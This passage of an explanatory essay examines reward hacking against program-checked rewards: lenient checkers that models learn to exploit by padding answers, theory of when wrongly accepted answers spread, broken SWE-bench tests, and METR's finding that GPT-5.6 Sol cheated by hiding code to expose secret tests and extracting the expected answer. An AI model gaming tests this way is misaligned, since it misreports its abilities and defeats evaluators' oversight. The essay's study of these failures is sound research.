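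Yoon and colleagues then trained models with such checks as the reward. Over five model settings, the average constraint score rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while the average rated quality of the answers fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10, with a drop in every setting. A language model rated the quality, so the exact size of the fall depends on its standards, though an answer of five digits is clearly not an explanation. The researchers also tried a reward that took account of how likely the answer would be if the model had seen only the request. This kept quality at 4.59, but the constraint score reached only 34.64, which suggests that models had earned part of the larger gain by neglecting the request. The constraints resembled the targets along the boat's route, since a good answer would satisfy them in the course of fulfilling the request.

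### A lenient checker beside an exact one

To measure how much harm a weak checker does, researchers need a more reliable way to judge the same answers. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task that makes this possible. It uses an authorization policy, which is a list of rules that allow or block actions by a piece of software. The model had to say whether the policy allows or blocks an action and name the features of the situation responsible. The policy used ten features, such as the tool and the target domain, which can combine in 124,416 ways. A program can check every combination to determine exactly which features settle a decision.

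The exact reward starts from two fractions. Precision, *P*, is the share of the named features that matter to the decision, and recall, *R*, is the share of a sufficient set of features that the model named. The score combines them,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

and the program subtracts penalties for long answers and wrong decisions. The lenient checker asked only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision. If three features settle it, naming those three satisfies both checkers. Naming the three and five irrelevant ones also satisfies the lenient checker, but precision is now 3/8 and the exact score falls to about 0.55.

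Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each of several checkers. The exact program scored every answer but affected training only in the control runs. All runs started from a model with an exact score of 0.731 on policies it had not trained on. Where the table gives two numbers, they come from two runs.

| Reward during training | Exact score after training |
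|---|---|
| Exact program (the control) | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Are the named features enough? | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Is the allow-or-block decision right? | 0.714 |
| Exact rule with random errors in 15% of features | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Exact rule for a policy with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Language model that identifies the named features | 0.865 |

At the end of the first run with the lenient checker, the checker's score was 0.940, although the exact score had fallen to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in some cases naming eight features when three determined the decision. The same model improved in the control, where it received the exact reward, so training itself was not the problem. On average, the exact score was about 0.22 lower with the lenient checker than in the control.

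The lenient checker computed its rule exactly, but the rule did not account for padding, so the loss came from a specification error rather than an estimation error. The language model judge had to interpret what the answer said, and training against it did no measurable harm. The learned judge was the better reward in this test because it assessed the right thing, although the researchers ran it only once.

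Rewarding only the decision is the closest parallel to checking only the final number in mathematics. Nearly every answer already gave the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 training steps the rewards within each group were equal and the model learned nothing. The model's explanations stayed poor while the checker reported a perfect score.

The evidence that the lenient checker does harm is stronger than the evidence for how much harm it does. It did harm in all ten further runs, which used different software and model settings, but the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, and the researchers could not explain why it was so much smaller than in the earlier runs. Their models were also small and the task narrow.

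### When wrong answers crowd out correct ones

A checker that accepts some wrong answers doesn't always cause harm, since training may still favour the correct ones. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when it does not. They assume a checker that never changes and never rejects a correct answer. Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that the checker accepts, and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Correct answers then make up *p*(1 − *q*) of the total, and they become rarer when

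$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The right-hand side is the increase in correct answers from the checker accepting more answers, and the left-hand side is the decrease from a larger share of accepted answers being wrong. Suppose *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while *q* rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The average reward rises by a fifth, but the share of correct answers falls from 40 to 36 percent.

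Another condition determines whether wrongly accepted answers gain on correct ones. Let *s*_G, *s*_H and *s*_N be the directions in which a small change to the model's parameters most quickly raises the log-probability of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers. The wrong share *q* grows if and only if

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if wrongly accepted answers benefit even more than correct ones from changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones. The second is never negative and grows with *q*, so wrong answers that have become common tend to become even more common.

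The simplest case is a model that can give only three answers, one of each kind, with a separate parameter for each. The first term is then −1 and the squared length is 2, so the condition reduces to *q* > 1/2, and whichever accepted answer is already more common gains on the other. A language model's answers, however, share parameters, so a trick that starts out rare can spread if training on other answers also strengthens it. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, correctness fell throughout when half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30 percent were wrong, and kept rising when 10 percent were wrong.

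They also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence. The checker looked at only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the earlier digits wrong. After training, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. The researchers had planted the hint and, in some earlier training examples, taught the model to copy it, so the result shows how bad the problem can get, but not how often it arises. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions an unplanned case in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

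The training record alone can't show whether this is happening. A wrongly accepted answer gets a reward of 1, just as a correct one does, so the answers, rewards and parameter updates would look the same if every accepted answer had been correct. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor limited to this record can distinguish the two cases. When they checked a quarter of the accepted answers against the full solution and used the results to correct the training, 95.2 percent of answers were correct.

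### Faulty tests in SWE-bench

Arunkumar and colleagues call the checkers for mathematics and code exact. OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks cast doubt on that claim for code. Developers use these benchmarks mainly to compare finished models, but the same kind of test can also provide the reward during training.

SWE-bench uses problems that programmers have already fixed in open-source projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. Its own fix must pass hidden tests for the problem and other tests that check that the rest of the software still works. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such tasks that engineers screened for faults at OpenAI's request.

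OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these tasks (27.6 percent) that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, which is about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the full set. In one, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests cover three problems but the description covers only one of them.

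Because the audit started from tasks that a model failed, it mostly found tests that reject good fixes. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a separate 2026 audit by Rajan that found the opposite problem. In 28.5 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the tests accept an incorrect fix.

OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, after models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of 286 tasks that an automatic filter had marked as suspicious. In one, AI agents examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken (27.4 percent of all public tasks). In the other, software engineers counted 249 (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the public tasks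 are broken. The agent and researcher review found that 4.1 percent of all tasks were broken mainly because their tests were so thin that an incomplete fix could pass, while the engineers put this figure at 9.4 percent.

Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6 percent of all tasks were sound, so a model with a pass rate of 80.3 percent must have passed some broken ones. It may have happened to use the right unstated name, passed with an incomplete fix or memorized the original fix. In the earlier audit, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and that the model had learned details of at least one from published release notes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from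 the projects' histories.

OpenAI conducted these audits itself, on benchmarks where it competes. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points to a possible strategic motive, since leaked solutions can make rivals look better on a benchmark. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the second audit came out alongside a new OpenAI model. The tasks are public, so anyone can check the examples, but the percentages depend on how strictly OpenAI's reviewers defined a fault.

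According to OpenAI, these faults arise because programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change in a project where they could talk to one another. Game scores have a similar problem because game makers wrote them for human players. It is less clear how much such faults harm training. Arunkumar and colleagues found that accepting wrong answers did more damage than rejecting correct ones, but they also cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues, with random errors on school mathematics, in which rejecting correct answers did more harm.

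### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, the research organization METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). But the model often passed by cheating. According to METR (2026), it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal one task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer.

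METR's standard rule is to count cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a much wider interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the longest tasks had no data left. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

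The model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations. The programs that marked the tasks had recorded passes, so their results could not settle which figure was right. METR had to decide what counted as a success. Its definition of cheating covers both exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so whether a strategy is forbidden or clever depends partly on how the task is written.

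METR wanted to know how long a software task the model could do, and a model that extracts the expected answer has not done the task. The figure of over 270 hours is preferable only to someone who treats the programs' marks as the real objective.

### What checkers do well, and formal proof

Program-checked rewards still have practical advantages. Once someone has written a test, a computer can run it on a great many answers at little expense. The same answer should get the same reward each time, although OpenAI mentions tests in the original SWE-bench that could fail solely because of how the software was set up. People can also read a test, find a line that requires a name the task never stated, and delete it, which they can't do with a reward model's parameters.

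Developers can also inspect a checker before training. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote pairs of explanations of known quality and measured how often each checker preferred the worse one, counting ties as half. The rate was 21 percent for the lenient checker and 50 percent, no better than chance, for the checker that looked only at the decision. Together with a short trial run, these rates indicated which checkers would do harm, but such an audit needs a better standard to compare the checker with.

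A program-checked reward is computed like a game score. The checker, like the points counter in CoastRunners, applies one fixed rule to every answer, including kinds of answer that nobody foresaw. However, players can take points as the goal of a game, while someone who asks for a bug fix already has a goal, which isn't met if the tests pass but the bug remains. The boat also earned its points by playing the game, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol passed some tasks by gaining access to the hidden tests or the answer.

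Among program-checked rewards, the reward for a formal proof is most like the reward for winning at Go. Each step of the proof must follow from earlier ones by a stated rule, and a program can check that it does. An accepted proof covers every case in the statement, while tests cover only the inputs someone chose.

Bottman and Oblomkov trained two code models to judge whether programs are correct. A model can support "buggy" with an input on which the program fails, but no set of ordinary tests confirms "correct" for every input. The reward was *b* for an unchecked "correct" and *r* for "buggy" with a working counterexample. If the model finds a counterexample to a buggy program with probability *p*, its expected reward is *pr* for trying to show the bug and *b* for answering "correct". To a first approximation, training therefore keeps the model honest about buggy programs if *pr* > *b*.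 For a model that succeeds 73.5 percent of the time, *r* has to be more than 1.36 times *b*. But *r* can also be too high. When *pr* was three times *b*, both models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

Their logic task avoids this conflict because a program can check a certificate for either answer. The model gets facts and rules and has to determine whether a conclusion follows from them. If it does, the certificate is a proof. Otherwise, the certificate is a complete list of everything that does follow, and the program checks that the rules add nothing to the list and that the conclusion isn't on it. When the models were rewarded only for certificates that passed, they recognized between 90 and 99.5 percent of the cases where the conclusion did not follow.

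A proof checker can't check whether the statement is the one people wanted to prove. Suppose a researcher wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly writes the condition as "*n* is even and *n* is odd". No number meets that condition, so the statement is trivially true, and the checker would accept a proof of a line or two. The model would get its full reward for a valid proof that proves nothing about primes. To catch this, someone who knows the intended theorem has to read the statement, though that usually takes far less work than checking a long proof by hand.
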